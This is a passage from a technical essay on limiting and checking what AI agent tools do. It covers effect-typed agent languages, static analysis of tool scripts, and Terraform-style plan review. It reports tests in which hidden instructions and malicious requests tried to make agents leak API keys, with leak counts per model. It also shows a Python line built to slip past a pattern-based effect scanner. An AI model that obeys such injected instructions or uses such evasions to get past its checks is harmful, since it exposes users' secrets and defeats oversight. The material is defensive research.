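The order matters for `ApprovedApply`, which requires an approval request before any write. Moving the write above the request would leave the row of `apply` unchanged, since a set has no order. Let g be a request for approval and w a write. `apply` asks for approval and then writes if the answer is yes, so its possible sequences are g and gw. The rule allows the empty sequence and any sequence of g's and w's that starts with g. The compiler checks every sequence the code could produce, including the beginnings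 of sequences in case the program stops halfway:

{empty, g, gw} ⊆ {empty} ∪ {sequences of g and w that start with g}

The inclusion holds, so `apply` passes. In general there are three outcomes:

| Sequences the code may produce | What the compiler does |
|---|---|
| g or gw | Accepts it and needs no further check of the order |
| wg only | Rejects it |
| Either gw or wg, depending on something unknown | Accepts it and leaves a monitor in place |

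The monitor is a small state machine that reads requests as they arrive. In this example, it starts in a state meaning "no approval requested yet". A g moves it to a state that allows writes. If a w arrives before a g, the monitor stops the program before any handler or outside system receives the request.

How often the compiler can omit the monitor depends on who decides the order of the calls. In `apply`, the developer fixed the order. If a model had both operations as tools and could call them in any order, the summary would have to include the case where a write comes first, so the compiler would have to leave a monitor in. The monitor would still stop the forbidden write before it ran, but the user would only find out about it halfway through the task, after earlier calls had made their changes.

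The rule also requires only a request for approval, not approval itself, and it allows any number of writes after a single request. The `if` in `apply` checks the answer. The host has to determine whether the person agreed to this particular patch, by checking the actual arguments and the history before it carries out a write. The rows don't contain arguments either, so `Repo.read` covers every file in the repository. EffectWorld's `event:{event_id}` is more precise.

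### What Tan and colleagues proved and tested

The central theorem about ETAS is that, in every finite run of a well-typed program, the host carries out only operations in the program's effect row, and the sequence of requests is one that the summary allows. Further theorems show that no run violates a trace rule, whether the compiler checked the rule in advance or left the check to a monitor, and that a handler can't remove a request from the record. These theorems assume complete mediation, meaning that the program can affect the outside world only through the host's checks.

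The tests of these safety features were small, and Tan and colleagues wrote the programs themselves. They built a coding agent called Nomo in ETAS and tested the 1,417-line part that decides which files to read. They ran it in ten scenarios with scripted model replies. It finished normally in four and refused at the expected point in the other six. Local handlers dealt correctly with all 19 requests in the ten runs.

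They also gave the compiler six short programs. It accepted the two valid ones and rejected the other four, each of which had a deliberate fault: a missing approval, an approval after the write, a forbidden write hidden by a handler, or a write missing from the declared row. Separately, they compared a Python model of the trace rules with a direct check on short sequences of requests, and the two agreed in all 419,712 comparisons.

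This is good evidence that the checks work as designed. But a handful of programs built to pass or fail can't show how often the compiler would catch a mistake in ordinary agent code, reject something harmless, or have to fall back on a monitor. The larger measurements in *ETAS* are of other benefits of the language, such as a 67.8% cut in input tokens across twelve synthetic workflows.

### When the agent writes the typed program

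*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a new Scala program for each step. The paper's system, TACIT, is an MCP server with a tool that accepts Scala code, so existing agents can connect to it without modification. TACIT runs the code only if it passes the compiler's checks.

TACIT tracks capabilities instead of named effects. A capability is an object that gives access to something, such as a file handle or a network connection, and code that doesn't hold one can't use the resource. An experimental feature of Scala 3 records in each type which capabilities a value can use. A function that takes a string and writes it to file f has the type

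String ->{f} Unit

and the braces contain its capture set. A function with the type String -> String has an empty capture set, so it is pure and can't write files or contact the network. The set is an over-approximation, like an effect row.

The system can also limit how long access lasts. To use files, the agent's code requests a directory and receives a capability that works only inside one block of code. If the code tries to save the capability for use outside that block, the capability's type would have to refer to something that no longer exists, so the compiler rejects the code. TACIT compiles the agent's code in a "safe mode" that bans ways to bypass these type checks, including unchecked type conversions and reflection.

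Purity lets TACIT protect private data even from an agent that has to work with it. When the agent reads a secret file, it gets the text in a wrapper called `Classified`. It can transform the text only with pure functions, and the result is also wrapped. If it prints the result, the user's terminal shows the text while the model receives only asterisks. This addresses a problem that a list of effects alone does not. If the medical appointment in Doshi and colleagues' calendar example had been `Classified`, the agent could not have revealed the appointment's nature in an ordinary email.

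Capture sets can, however, be a loose bound on changes. A file handle in TACIT's library allows reading, writing and deleting, so a function that only reads the file can have the same capture set as one that deletes it. A user who wants to know whether a function will delete the file would need separate handles for each kind of access.

### What typed code costs the agent

Odersky and colleagues tested how well the wrapper protects secrets on a sample project with a folder of API keys and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 hidden instructions to reveal secrets, and added 11 malicious tasks in which the user asked for the secrets outright or under a pretext. With the wrapper, neither of the two models leaked anything in 131 trials. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 of the 11 malicious tasks and MiniMax M2.5 in 8, and MiniMax also leaked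 in 3 of the 120 other trials. The tests didn't measure whether the types prevent unwanted deletions or purchases.

The wrapper did not make the agents less useful. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with it and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it. Odersky and colleagues think Sonnet's gap may be an artefact of their set-up, since the model often ran out of turns or time.

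To measure the cost of writing typed programs, they compared TACIT with ordinary tool calls on two benchmarks. τ²-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, and SWE-bench Lite consists of 300 real software issues. The figures are percentages of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | Model | Ordinary tool calls | Typed Scala |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | gpt-oss-120b | 43.8 | 45.2 |
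| τ²-bench, airline | MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4 | 61.0 |
| τ²-bench, airline | DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8 | 58.6 |
| τ²-bench, retail | gpt-oss-120b | 53.3 | 57.0 |
| τ²-bench, retail | MiniMax M2.5 | 75.1 | 77.5 |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| SWE-bench Lite | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.3 | 41.7 |

The agents did slightly better on customer service with typed code, perhaps because structured results and compiler errors gave them clearer feedback. The drop on SWE-bench Lite was five issues out of 300. Between 0.3% and 7.9% of the programs failed to compile at first, and the agents usually fixed them in one or two attempts. I would have expected the agents to do much worse with an experimental feature that has so few examples in the training data.

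Odersky and colleagues also compared TACIT with CaMeL, which protects agents by tracking where data came from while a program runs. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of hidden malicious instructions, TACIT blocked all but one of 1,926 attacks across two models, about the same as CaMeL. But with OpenAI's o4-mini-high, agents using TACIT completed 52.9% of the office tasks, against 81.4% in CaMeL's published results. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on travel tasks, the figures were 64.3% for TACIT and 1.4% for CaMeL. Odersky and colleagues call the two systems' usefulness comparable, which understates these differences.

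### What the checker takes on trust

Suppose a developer gives `archive_logs` this signature:

```text
archive_logs : Directory →{Archive.create} Text
```

The tool's signature leaves out the deletion of the original logs. The compiler cannot detect the omission because the tool's code is on someone else's server. It correctly infers from the incomplete signature that a program calling only this tool has at most the effect {Archive.create}, so it accepts the program under a signature that forbids deletions. When the program runs, the tool deletes the logs.

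In Lucassen's system, the compiler checks the effects a programmer declares for a function against the function's body. It can't do this for an opaque tool, because it has no access to the tool's body. Effect types therefore carry a tool's declaration faithfully through loops, branches and sub-agents whether or not the declaration is true.

The proofs about agent languages contain this assumption in different forms. The appendix to *ETAS* assumes that the host's basic operations produce no unreported effects. Liu (2026) assumes even more about tools in λ_A, a small mathematical language for describing agents. Liu used the proof assistant Coq to prove that well-typed λ_A programs don't go wrong in undefined ways and that agent loops stop after a set number of rounds, but the proofs assume that every tool returns an answer. Tools in λ_A also have plain function types, so one that capitalises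 a sentence and one that empties a mailbox can have the same type. Liu leaves an effect system to later work.

In Liu's survey of 835 agent configurations from GitHub, a checker that read only the configuration files reported errors in 94.1%. Liu examined 50 of the reports by hand and found that 23 were false alarms, because Python code or an environment variable supplied the missing part. An effect checker would have the same problem with existing agents, because no single program contains everything the agent can do.

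A reasonable defense of ETAS and TACIT is that they greatly reduce how much anyone has to trust. A tool written in ETAS can't affect the outside world directly. It has to send a request to the host, which carries it out only if the operation is in the effect row and a separate permission check accepts the actual arguments. The compiler checks the tool's body like any other code, so only the host's basic operations have to be trusted, not every tool built from them.

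TACIT makes a similar trade. In its threat model, the agent's model and code are hostile, but the compiler, the runtime and the capability library are trusted. The reusable part of that library is about 1,000 lines of Scala, which people can review once and use for many agents. Library authors can still mark code as safe when the compiler can't confirm it. A machine-checked proof covers the underlying type system but not yet the safe mode. The types don't cover outside programs, which are restricted only by a list of permitted commands. Odersky and colleagues give `sbt`, Scala's build tool, as an example of a command to permit, although it runs whatever code a project's build files contain. They also recommend a sandbox.

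This reply works for tools that run under the host's control. If `archive_logs` were an ETAS tool, it could delete a file only by requesting a deletion, and the compiler would find the request in its body. When a tool runs on a remote server, the host can see only the message that starts it. A row such as `![Network.send]` would describe that message accurately but would not show the user what the tool does to the logs. The Mythos incident stemmed from the same weakness, since the model's simulation was offline only if someone had configured the network correctly, and no compiler checks that.

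A cautious developer could give every remote tool a row that contains all effects, as MCP's defaults do. The bound would be sound, but any program that called a remote tool would inherit all those effects and fail to type-check against a read-only signature. To justify a narrower row, someone has to vouch for the tool or examine its code.

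## The case for analysing the tool's code by abstract interpretation

Anyone who has the code of `archive_logs` can find out what it deletes without relying on its author's description. Running the tool in a test directory would show one day's deletions, but a sound bound on its deletions has to cover every day and every directory. Static analysis is meant to cover them all by examining the code without running it. In 1977, Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced a general theory of this kind of analysis, which they called abstract interpretation.

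The main advantage of abstract interpretation is that it works from the code rather than from someone's description of it, so it can find a deletion that the author forgot to mention or concealed. Someone other than the author can also run the analysis. For example, a company could analyse an open-source server before installing it and again after each update.

### Running a program on summaries

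Abstract interpretation runs a program on summaries of values instead of the values themselves. The summary of a number might be an interval, such as "between 0 and 9", and the summary of a file path might be a pattern. For each operation in the language, the analyser has a transfer function, a rule that turns summaries of the inputs into a summary of the output. For example, adding 1 to "between 0 and 9" gives "between 1 and 10".

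Summaries are ordered by how specific they are. A summary s is at least as specific as a summary t, written s ⊑ t, if γ(s) ⊆ γ(t), where γ(s) is the set of values that s covers. The summary ⊥, or "bottom", covers no values, and ⊤ covers every value.

Where two branches of a program meet, the analyser replaces their summaries, s and t, with the join, s ⊔ t, the most specific summary that covers both. For example, the join of "between 0 and 3" and "between 8 and 9" is "between 0 and 9", which also covers 5, a value neither branch can produce.

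For a loop, the analyser applies the rules repeatedly until the summaries stop changing. With a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 1, they might never stop, because the interval grows from [0, 0] to [0, 1] to [0, 2] and so on. A step called widening prevents this by replacing the growing upper end with ∞. Another pass through the loop leaves the new interval, [0, ∞), unchanged, so the analysis finishes, but the interval includes many values that the counter never reaches.

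The result is sound if every transfer function covers everything the real operation can do. For an operation f and its transfer function f♯, the condition is

{ f(x) : x ∈ γ(s) } ⊆ γ(f♯(s)) for every summary s

Joins and widening only enlarge a summary, so if every transfer function meets the condition, it follows step by step through the program that the final summary covers every possible run. When the summaries describe effects, the computed set of effects Ê contains the true set E. But this guarantee fails if any transfer function is wrong, and a real language has thousands of library functions that each need one.

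### Analysing `archive_logs` by hand

The following shell script is a version of `archive_logs` short enough to analyse by hand. It moves the logs without compressing them and ignores their age. It also has a default directory and ends by running a command from a configuration file, both of which are common in real scripts.

```sh
1   if [ $# -gt 0 ]; then        # did the caller give a directory?
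2       dir="$1"
3   else
4       dir=/var/log
5   fi
6   for f in "$dir"/*.log; do
7       mv "$f" /srv/archive/
8   done
9   hook=$(cat /etc/archive_logs.conf)
10  $hook                        # run the configured command
```

The analyser can summarise a path either exactly or by a prefix. The summary `/srv/app/*` covers every path that begins with `/srv/app/`, at any depth. The join of two different paths is the longest prefix they share. These summaries need no widening, because a prefix has finite length and can only get shorter.

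Suppose also that callers may choose `/srv/app/tmp` or `/srv/app/logs`, or leave the directory out. The join of the two paths is `/srv/app/*`, which already includes directories that callers can't choose, such as `/srv/app/config`. At line 5, the analyser joins this with the default, `/var/log`. The two share only the first slash, so the summary of `dir` becomes `/*`, which covers the whole disk.

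The rule for `mv` is that it deletes the original and creates or overwrites a file at the destination. The middle column below shows how the analysis then proceeds, and the last column shows what happens if the analyser knows the actual argument.

| After line | Any permitted call | `archive_logs(dir="/srv/app/tmp")` |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | `dir` is `/srv/app/*` | `dir` is `/srv/app/tmp` |
| 4 | `dir` is `/var/log` | Line 4 never runs |
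| 5 | `dir` is `/*` | `dir` is `/srv/app/tmp` |
| 8 | Deletes `/*`, writes `/srv/archive/*` | Deletes `/srv/app/tmp/*`, writes `/srv/archive/*` |
| 10 | ⊤ | ⊤ |

Up to line 8, the bound on any permitted call is sound but nearly useless, because it allows deletions anywhere when only three directories are possible. A finer summary would help. For example, the analyser could keep a list of exact paths and use a prefix only when the list gets long, or it could keep the ending `.log` as well as the prefix.

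Giving the analyser the argument helps even more, because it can then ignore the default and avoid the join that widened the bound. The tool's schema requires `dir`, so no valid call uses the default, but an analyser that has only the script can't take this into account. To get the narrower bound, a host could repeat the analysis for each call or use a template with `dir` left open.

Line 10 then loses all of this precision. The configuration file could contain any command, so the only sound summary of line 10 is ⊤, and joining ⊤ with the bound from the earlier lines gives ⊤. The analyser could read the file and use the rule for whatever command it finds there, but the bound would hold only until somebody edited the file. The tool's author could also restrict the command to a short fixed list. Failing that, a report that keeps the lines separate ("line 7 deletes files in `/srv/app/tmp`, line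 10 may do anything") is more useful to a person than ⊤, but a program deciding whether to skip the confirmation dialog would have to treat the two alike.

Even without the hook, the bound "deletes `/srv/app/tmp/*`" could be wrong if `/srv/app/tmp` is a symbolic link, a name that redirects to another location. If the link points to `/srv/billing`, the script will remove the billing logs, even though every path it uses begins with `/srv/app/tmp/`. The error comes from the transfer function for `mv`, which treats a file's name as its location.

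Reading the script more carefully can't fix this, because links are part of the state of the disk. The analyst can assume there are none, or check for them just before the call, though somebody could still add one after the check. Otherwise, the analysis has to include everywhere a link might lead, which usually means the whole disk. Paths containing `..` cause a similar problem. For example, `/srv/app/../../home` begins with `/srv/app/` but normally refers to `/home`.

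### Analysers for shell scripts

Scripts much like this one have destroyed a lot of data. In 2015, an updater for the Steam game service deleted every file its user had permission to delete. The script looked up its own directory, stored the path in the variable `STEAMROOT`, and later ran `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*` to empty that directory. If the lookup failed, the variable was empty, and the command became `rm -rf /*`.

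In *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues present SaSh, an analyser that finds such bugs before a script runs. It uses symbolic execution, which is related to abstract interpretation but follows each branch separately and records the conditions for reaching it. SaSh summarises text by its prefix, suffix and the number of words the shell might split it into. For outside commands such as `rm`, it uses specifications that experts wrote by hand. In the Steam script, it follows the case where the lookup fails, finds that `rm` would then delete `/*`, and reports the line. This takes 4.8 seconds, although 342 lines separate the lookup from the deletion.

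Lazarek and colleagues collected 61 real scripts with 116 documented bugs. SaSh found 115 of the bugs, 97 of them within a second. ShellCheck, the standard checker for shell scripts, which looks for suspicious patterns in the text, found 42. Once the bugs were fixed, SaSh stopped reporting them, while ShellCheck kept warning about seven of those it had found. These results probably overstate how well SaSh would do on other scripts, because the researchers drew up its list of bug types after reviewing these same scripts. The 70 previously unknown bugs that SaSh found across 44 open-source projects, such as PyTorch and Kubernetes, are better evidence. Maintainers had accepted 27 of the fixes when the paper was written.

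The one bug that SaSh missed was in a Debian installation script. With a certain option, the script prints a list of packages and then deletes the directory that the user named. SaSh can represent this deletion but doesn't report it, because scripts often delete a directory that the user names, and nothing in the code shows that this user only wanted a list.

SaSh is very good at finding bugs, but it doesn't compute a sound bound on a script's effects. If a command has no specification, SaSh treats it as having no effects. It goes through most loops only three times by default, and it ignores code that a script runs in response to signals. The hook in `archive_logs` could therefore delete the whole disk without a warning. Lazarek and colleagues chose these rules deliberately, arguing that almost any script is dangerous in some strange environment, so an analyser that warned about every possibility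 would flag nearly every part of every program. The rules suit a developer looking for mistakes, but a host that wants to let a call run without asking the user needs the opposite default, since the lack of a warning may only mean that SaSh had no specification for a command.

Writing those specifications is a lot of work. *Caruca* (2025) describes how to derive them automatically by running a command and recording its system calls and the state of the file system before and after. This could let an analyser cover many more commands. But the recordings have the same weakness as the traces in *Contract2Tool*, so a bound that depends on them may be unsound.

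The largest study of this kind concerns Debian, a version of Linux whose packages include scripts that run with full privileges when a user installs or removes the package. *Sources of Inter-package Conflicts in Debian* (2011) judged that a formal description could not, in general, capture everything these scripts do. Becker, Jeannerod and colleagues (2020), in *Analysing installation scenarios of Debian packages*, nevertheless set out to analyse all 28,814 scripts. Their system, CoLiS, translates each script into a small language with an exact definition, then computes a formula that relates the file system before the script runs to the file system afterwards.

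A formula of this sort can reveal properties of a script that a list of effects can't. For example, CoLiS checks whether a script is idempotent by comparing the formula for running it once with the formula for running it twice. A tool author who wasn't sure how to set `idempotentHint` could use such a check. *The CoLiS Platform for the Analysis of Maintainer Scripts*, a later account of the project, reports that the system found over 150 violations of Debian's policy that led to bug reports, and that developers had fixed more than two thirds of them.

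Becker and colleagues also aimed at finding bugs, because they considered a real operating system too complex to model completely. Their model of paths ignores symbolic links, and they assume that no other process interferes. But CoLiS suits a sound analysis in one respect, because it rejects any script it can't translate, as it did with 23% of them. It would have rejected `archive_logs` because of the pattern `*.log`. According to *ShellFuzzer* (2024), ABASH, an older analyser that applies abstract interpretation to Bash scripts, found bugs in open-source projects but can't guarantee soundness either, because the shell language is so dynamic.

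### Analysers for software packages

Developers who use other people's packages have a similar problem on a larger scale. A program may depend on hundreds of packages, and few developers read all that code to find out which packages can write files or contact the network. Google (2023) announced Capslock, a tool that reports such capabilities for packages in the Go programming language. It follows the chain of calls from each function in a package. If a chain can end in a standard-library function that opens a file, Capslock reports that the package can access files.

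Capslock's analysis is much simpler than the one of `archive_logs`. It doesn't track which file a function opens, and it assumes that every block of code might run. The *Caveats* page of Google's documentation for the tool gives the example of a function that reads a file only if one of its parameters is true. Capslock assigns the file capability to every caller of that function, including those that always pass false.

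When Capslock can't follow a piece of code, it gives more information than a single ⊤. It reports each obstacle as a separate capability, with different labels for starting another program, running C code, and reflection, which lets a program examine and build its own parts while running. For a Go version of `archive_logs`, it would report roughly "accesses files, runs other programs", so a reader would know where to look next. Google acknowledges that Capslock doesn't warn about two threads writing to certain kinds of variable at the same moment, which can let a Go program do anything at all.

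McClintock and Dethridge's *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev* reports that 9% of public Go packages have an indirect dependency that can start other programs. For each of these packages, a strict analyser would have to answer "may change anything" unless it could identify and analyse the other program.

They also found that fewer than 2% of updates add a new capability. This suggests that the analysis can be useful even without a precise bound, because a developer can review a package once and then again only when its capabilities change. git-pkgs offers a small tool, capcheck, that saves a package's list of capabilities to a file and stops the build if a new version adds any. A company could do the same with the code of its agents' tools. If an update to a calendar tool added the ability to start other programs, the company would have a reason to review that update.

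*Auditing Rust Crates Effectively* (Zoghbi, Thien and colleagues, 2026) presents Cargo Scan, a tool that finds the places in a Rust package that could have dangerous effects and shows them to a developer, who decides whether they are acceptable. Cargo Scan classed about 3,500 of the 10,000 most popular packages as safe without human help. Where review was needed, people had to read a median of 0.2% of the lines. Rust's type and module system confines dangerous operations more than most languages do, so review is less likely to be this short for a tool written in Python or shell.

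### Metere's scheme for agent skills

Agent skills are a good place to try this approach because the host receives a skill's scripts along with its instructions. Each skill comes with a manifest in which its author lists the capabilities it needs. Metere proposes three checks on a skill and its runtime, the program that executes its calls. Once a skill passes, the runtime stops asking the user to confirm irreversible calls that the manifest allows, so an effect that the checks miss could occur without anyone having a chance to object.

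The first check is an abstract interpretation of the scripts, using a table of each library function's effects. In Python, `open(p, 'w')` counts as an irreversible write to any path covered by the summary of `p`, and `requests.get(u)` counts as contact with any host covered by the summary of `u`. If a script uses reflection, the analyser assigns ⊤ to the whole script. Starting another program also results in ⊤, unless that program is part of the skill and the analyser has examined it. `archive_logs` would fail because of its hook. Metere accepts this, and thinks the few skills that have to run arbitrary code shouldn't be candidates for the highest level of verification.

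In Metere's example, a skill downloads a web page and summarises it. Its manifest declares that it contacts `*.example.com` and reads from a cache directory, but the analysis finds that the script also writes to the cache. The operator can then add the write to the manifest or change the script.

The second check covers the model, which no analyser of scripts can predict. Every tool call passes through a function with the type

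dispatch : { e : Envelope | cap(e) ∈ D } → Result

An envelope e is a tool call together with the model's stated reasoning, cap(e) is the capability the call needs, and D is the set of capabilities the manifest declares. The function accepts an envelope only if cap(e) is in D. No compiler can inspect the calls in advance because the model writes them while the agent is running, so the published software raises an error when a call falls outside D. In practice, the runtime enforces a list of permitted capabilities, which works only if cap(e) is right. For a call to a remote tool, cap(e) may be only "calls a tool", and the first check can't examine the tool's code because the code isn't part of the skill.

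The third check is bounded model checking, which searches every possible session up to a fixed length for violations, meaning changes to the outside world without a matching approved call in the log. With |D| declared capabilities and K calls, there are (|D| + 1)ᴷ possible sequences, where the extra 1 stands for any undeclared capability. Ten capabilities and eight calls give about 214 million sequences, which a computer can work through.

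But Metere puts the typical length at about 100 calls. The example skill ends up with three capabilities, which gives 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, sequences. A constraint solver can sometimes settle such a question without trying every sequence, and according to Metere's example, the solver Z3 does so in a few seconds. The published software has no solver and tries the sequences one by one, so it can't check sequences anywhere near 100 calls long for this skill.

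The theorem that combines the three checks also has a flaw. Metere defines containment over everything in a session's record, including calls that the runtime refused. A model can always issue a call outside the manifest, and the second check can refuse that call but can't stop the model from issuing it, so the theorem is false as worded. Restricting the definition to effects that actually happen would fix this.

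The author ships the results of the checks with the skill, and the host runs the checks again when it loads the skill and compares the results. This may be the most useful part of the scheme, because the host doesn't have to trust the author's results and will detect if somebody changed a script after the original analysis. But repeating a check doesn't make it sound, because an analyser with no rule for some way of deleting files will miss the deletion both times.

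### Can existing tools supply the effect sets?

Metere claims that for mainstream scripting languages, the set of a program's effects is "finite, computable, and already produced by existing dataflow analyzers", and names Semgrep, CodeQL and Pyright as such tools. If this were true, most of the hard work would already be done.

The first two adjectives are wrong in general. Metere counts the affected path as part of an effect, and `archive_logs` can delete logs from any directory that its caller names, so no finite list covers its effects. Rice's theorem implies that no program can compute the exact set of effects for every script. An analyser can compute an over-approximation, which is all that Metere's own theorem about the first check requires.

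The paper also weakens the claim that tools already produce these sets. It explains that somebody still has to write the table that maps each language's library functions to capabilities. Without that table, Semgrep and CodeQL can't detect that a particular function deletes files. Pyright checks Python's types, which don't record effects.

Even with a table, finding some effects is easier than finding all of them. A rule that searches for `os.remove` reports only the deletions that match it, while a sound analysis must also account for deletions that match no rule, by assigning ⊤ to any code it doesn't understand. Mature tools may be a good foundation for such an analysis, but somebody would have to build it and show that it misses no effects.

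Metere's published software doesn't use any of the three tools by default. It searches the scripts for text patterns and sends four constructs to ⊤, among them `eval` and `exec`, which run text as code. Consider this line of Python:

```python
getattr(os, "rem" + "ove")(path)
```

The line deletes a file, but it contains neither the text `os.remove` nor any of the four constructs. Unless another pattern catches `getattr`, the scanner will report that the line has no effects. A malicious author could easily write such a line. Metere reports that the software passes 53 tests, including tests of pattern matching and tampering with the evidence, but these don't measure how many effects the scanner misses in real skills.

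SaSh, CoLiS and Capslock also count against the claim. Specialists built all three to analyse effects, and they acknowledge gaps in each, so it would be surprising if general-purpose tools had already solved the problem as a by-product.

A stricter default would bring Metere's scheme much closer to what its theorem guarantees. The analyser could accept only constructs for which it has a rule and map everything else to ⊤, much as CoLiS rejects scripts it can't translate. It would refuse many harmless skills, at least at first, but authors who wanted approval could write simpler scripts, such as an `archive_logs` without a hook.

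This analysis doesn't help a host whose copy of `archive_logs` runs on another company's server. That company could analyse the code and publish the resulting bound, but the host couldn't repeat the analysis without the code. It also couldn't tell whether the server was still running the analysed version.

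## The case for inspecting a plan before it is applied

A company that keeps its code private can still have its tool report what a call would change. The tool's server has the code, the arguments and access to the current state. For `archive_logs(dir="/srv/app/tmp")`, the server could look in the directory and report that the call would delete `web-0914.log` and `web-0921.log`. This list is more precise than a bound that covers every `.log` file there, and the host gets it without analysing any code. A person or a program can then approve the list before the tool deletes anything.

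For years, people who manage cloud infrastructure have inspected plans before applying them. With Terraform, a tool from HashiCorp, they write text files that describe the servers, networks and databases they want, a practice called infrastructure as code. Terraform then produces a plan listing the changes that would make the real infrastructure match the description, and by default it waits for someone to approve the plan. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) puts Terraform's market share at 62%. *Planning Behaviors*, HashiCorp's guide for Terraform's developers, sets the design principle that any action with externally visible side effects should go through a plan, though there are some historical exceptions.

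### From configuration to plan

Terraform's core contains no code for any particular cloud service. That code is in providers, which are plug-ins that each handle one service, such as Amazon's cloud, AWS. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* and HashiCorp's *Terraform Resource Instance Change Lifecycle* describe how the core and the providers produce a plan:

1. Terraform reads the configuration, the text files that state which resources should exist and with what settings.
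2. It loads the state file, its record of the resources it manages and the settings they had after the last run.
3. In a step called the refresh, each provider reads the real resources, in case somebody has changed them since.
4. Terraform compares the configuration with the refreshed state, and the provider computes what each resource would look like after the change.

The comparison gives one of these results for each resource:

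| What Terraform finds | Planned action |
|---|---|
| The configuration has the resource but the state doesn't | Create |
| Both have it, with different settings | Update |
| Both have it, but the service can't change one of the settings on an existing resource | Replace |
| The state has it but the configuration no longer does | Delete |
| Both have it, with the same settings | None |

Only the provider can determine whether a change is an update or a replacement, because that depends on the service. By default, a replacement deletes the old resource before creating the new one.

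The refresh makes the plan specific to the current state, but HashiCorp calls it a best effort. For example, some services accept a password but never return it, so the provider can't check whether it has changed. The provider also has to ignore meaningless differences, such as extra spaces in a JSON document, or plans would fill up with false changes. According to IBM's *New Feature*, Terraform before version 0.15.4 silently updated its records when it found that somebody had changed a resource outside Terraform. It now reports such changes.

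### One line that replaces a database

In *Terraform attempts to destroy existing aws_db_instance when trying to add storage_encrypted*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, a user wanted to encrypt an existing database. The user added the line `storage_encrypted = true` to the configuration and found that Terraform planned to destroy the database. The AWS provider's code marks this setting as one that forces a replacement. For a database named `orders`, the plan would look roughly like this:

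```text
  # aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
      ~ address           = "orders.c9x2.rds.amazonaws.com" -> (known after apply)
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true  # forces replacement
        # (other attributes hidden)
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The symbol `-/+` means that Terraform would delete the database and create a new, empty one. A reader could not tell this from the words "turn on encryption".

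The user's database was safe because the configuration also contained `prevent_destroy`, which makes Terraform reject any plan that would destroy the resource. But this setting is in the same file as the resource, where anyone who edits the configuration can remove it. An organisation can instead keep the rule elsewhere and apply it to every plan. Terraform can export a plan as JSON, in a format that HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* documents. The entry for `orders` would include:

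```json
{
  "address": "aws_db_instance.orders",
  "type": "aws_db_instance",
  "change": {
    "actions": ["delete", "create"],
    "before": { "storage_encrypted": false,
                "address": "orders.c9x2.rds.amazonaws.com" },
    "after": { "storage_encrypted": true },
    "after_unknown": { "address": true },
    "replace_paths": [["storage_encrypted"]]
  },
  "action_reason": "replace_because_cannot_update"
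}
```

Open Policy Agent is a widely used program that evaluates rules written in a language called Rego. This rule blocks any plan that would delete a database of this type:

```rego
package terraform.databases

deny contains msg if {
    some r in input.resource_changes
    r.type == "aws_db_instance"
    "delete" in r.change.actions
    msg := sprintf("%s would be deleted", [r.address])
}
```

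The rule also catches the replacement, because HashiCorp writes a replacement as a deletion plus a creation. The company does this so that a program can find every deletion by searching for one word. An automated pipeline would create the plan, save it, run the rule and stop if `deny` contained a message. *Defining OPA Policies* explains that HashiCorp's hosted service can enforce such rules on every run.

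In *Upgrading AWS RDS instance size, should I be using Terraform?*, a forum user called ooh asked how to enlarge a database without losing it. The person who replied suggested a check much like this one. They ranked it above `prevent_destroy` but below running Terraform with credentials that can't delete databases, because anyone who bypasses the pipeline also bypasses the check.

### Scoring a whole plan

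Rules can also evaluate a plan as a whole. In Open Policy Agent's *Terraform* tutorial, a rule calculates a plan's "blast radius" by adding up points for each change. Creating a server adds 1 point and deleting one adds 10. Creating a group of servers that grows and shrinks automatically adds 10 points, and deleting one adds 100. If the total is below 30 and the plan doesn't touch access permissions, the rule approves it without a human. For example, a plan to create one group and one server scores 11 and passes, while a plan to create three groups and one server scores 31 and fails.

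This rule would approve the plan to replace `orders` because it assigns no points for deleting a database. It would also approve a plan that creates a new administrator role. Its check on access permissions looks for resources whose type is exactly `aws_iam`, but the AWS provider's types have longer names, such as `aws_iam_role`.

It's a tutorial, but real rules can easily contain the same mistake. SaSh treats shell commands without a specification the same way. A safer rule would list the changes allowed without review and stop everything else.

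### Values that nobody knows yet

The plan for `orders` doesn't include the database's new address because AWS assigns the address when it creates the database. Terraform calls this an unknown value and displays it as "(known after apply)". Unknown values spread through a plan. For example, if the configuration passes that address to an application server, that setting on the server is unknown too.

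Many of the values a rule needs may be unknown. In Open Policy Agent's example, the plan for a single new server leaves 28 attributes unknown, including whether the server will have a public IP address. The JSON format omits unknown values from `after` and lists them under `after_unknown`. A rule that rejects public addresses but reads only `after` would find no such address and approve the server. Whoever writes the rule must decide how it handles an unknown value, and for a safety rule the sensible choice is to stop and ask.

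A plan can sometimes narrow down a value without knowing it exactly. HashiCorp's *Wire Format for Terraform Objects and Associated Values* defines several kinds of partial fact:

| Partial fact | Example |
|---|---|
| The value is not null | The database will have an address |
| The text starts with a given prefix | The link starts with `https://` |
| The number lies within given bounds | The port is between 1024 and 65535 |
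| The collection's length lies within given bounds | The network will have two to four subnets |

These facts can make other parts of the plan definite. Suppose the configuration creates a monitor only if the database has an address. Terraform can determine that the monitor should be created if the plan states that the address won't be null, even though the address itself is still unknown. A provider that puts a partial fact into its plan must return a final value consistent with it, and software that doesn't support the fact can safely treat the value as completely unknown.

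Unknown values can also make it unclear which action a resource needs. Suppose a fixed IP address belongs to a server, and moving it to another server sometimes requires replacing the address and sometimes only updating it. If the plan replaces the server, the new server's identifier is unknown, so the provider can't determine which action the address will need. It has to plan a replacement, the more severe possibility, because Terraform is meant to either carry out the plan or stop with an error.

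A Terraform plan is both a preview and the set of changes to apply, so if the provider plans a replacement out of caution, Terraform may replace a resource that could have stayed. This over-approximation can harm the user more than an unnecessary question would.

### What a provider has to deliver

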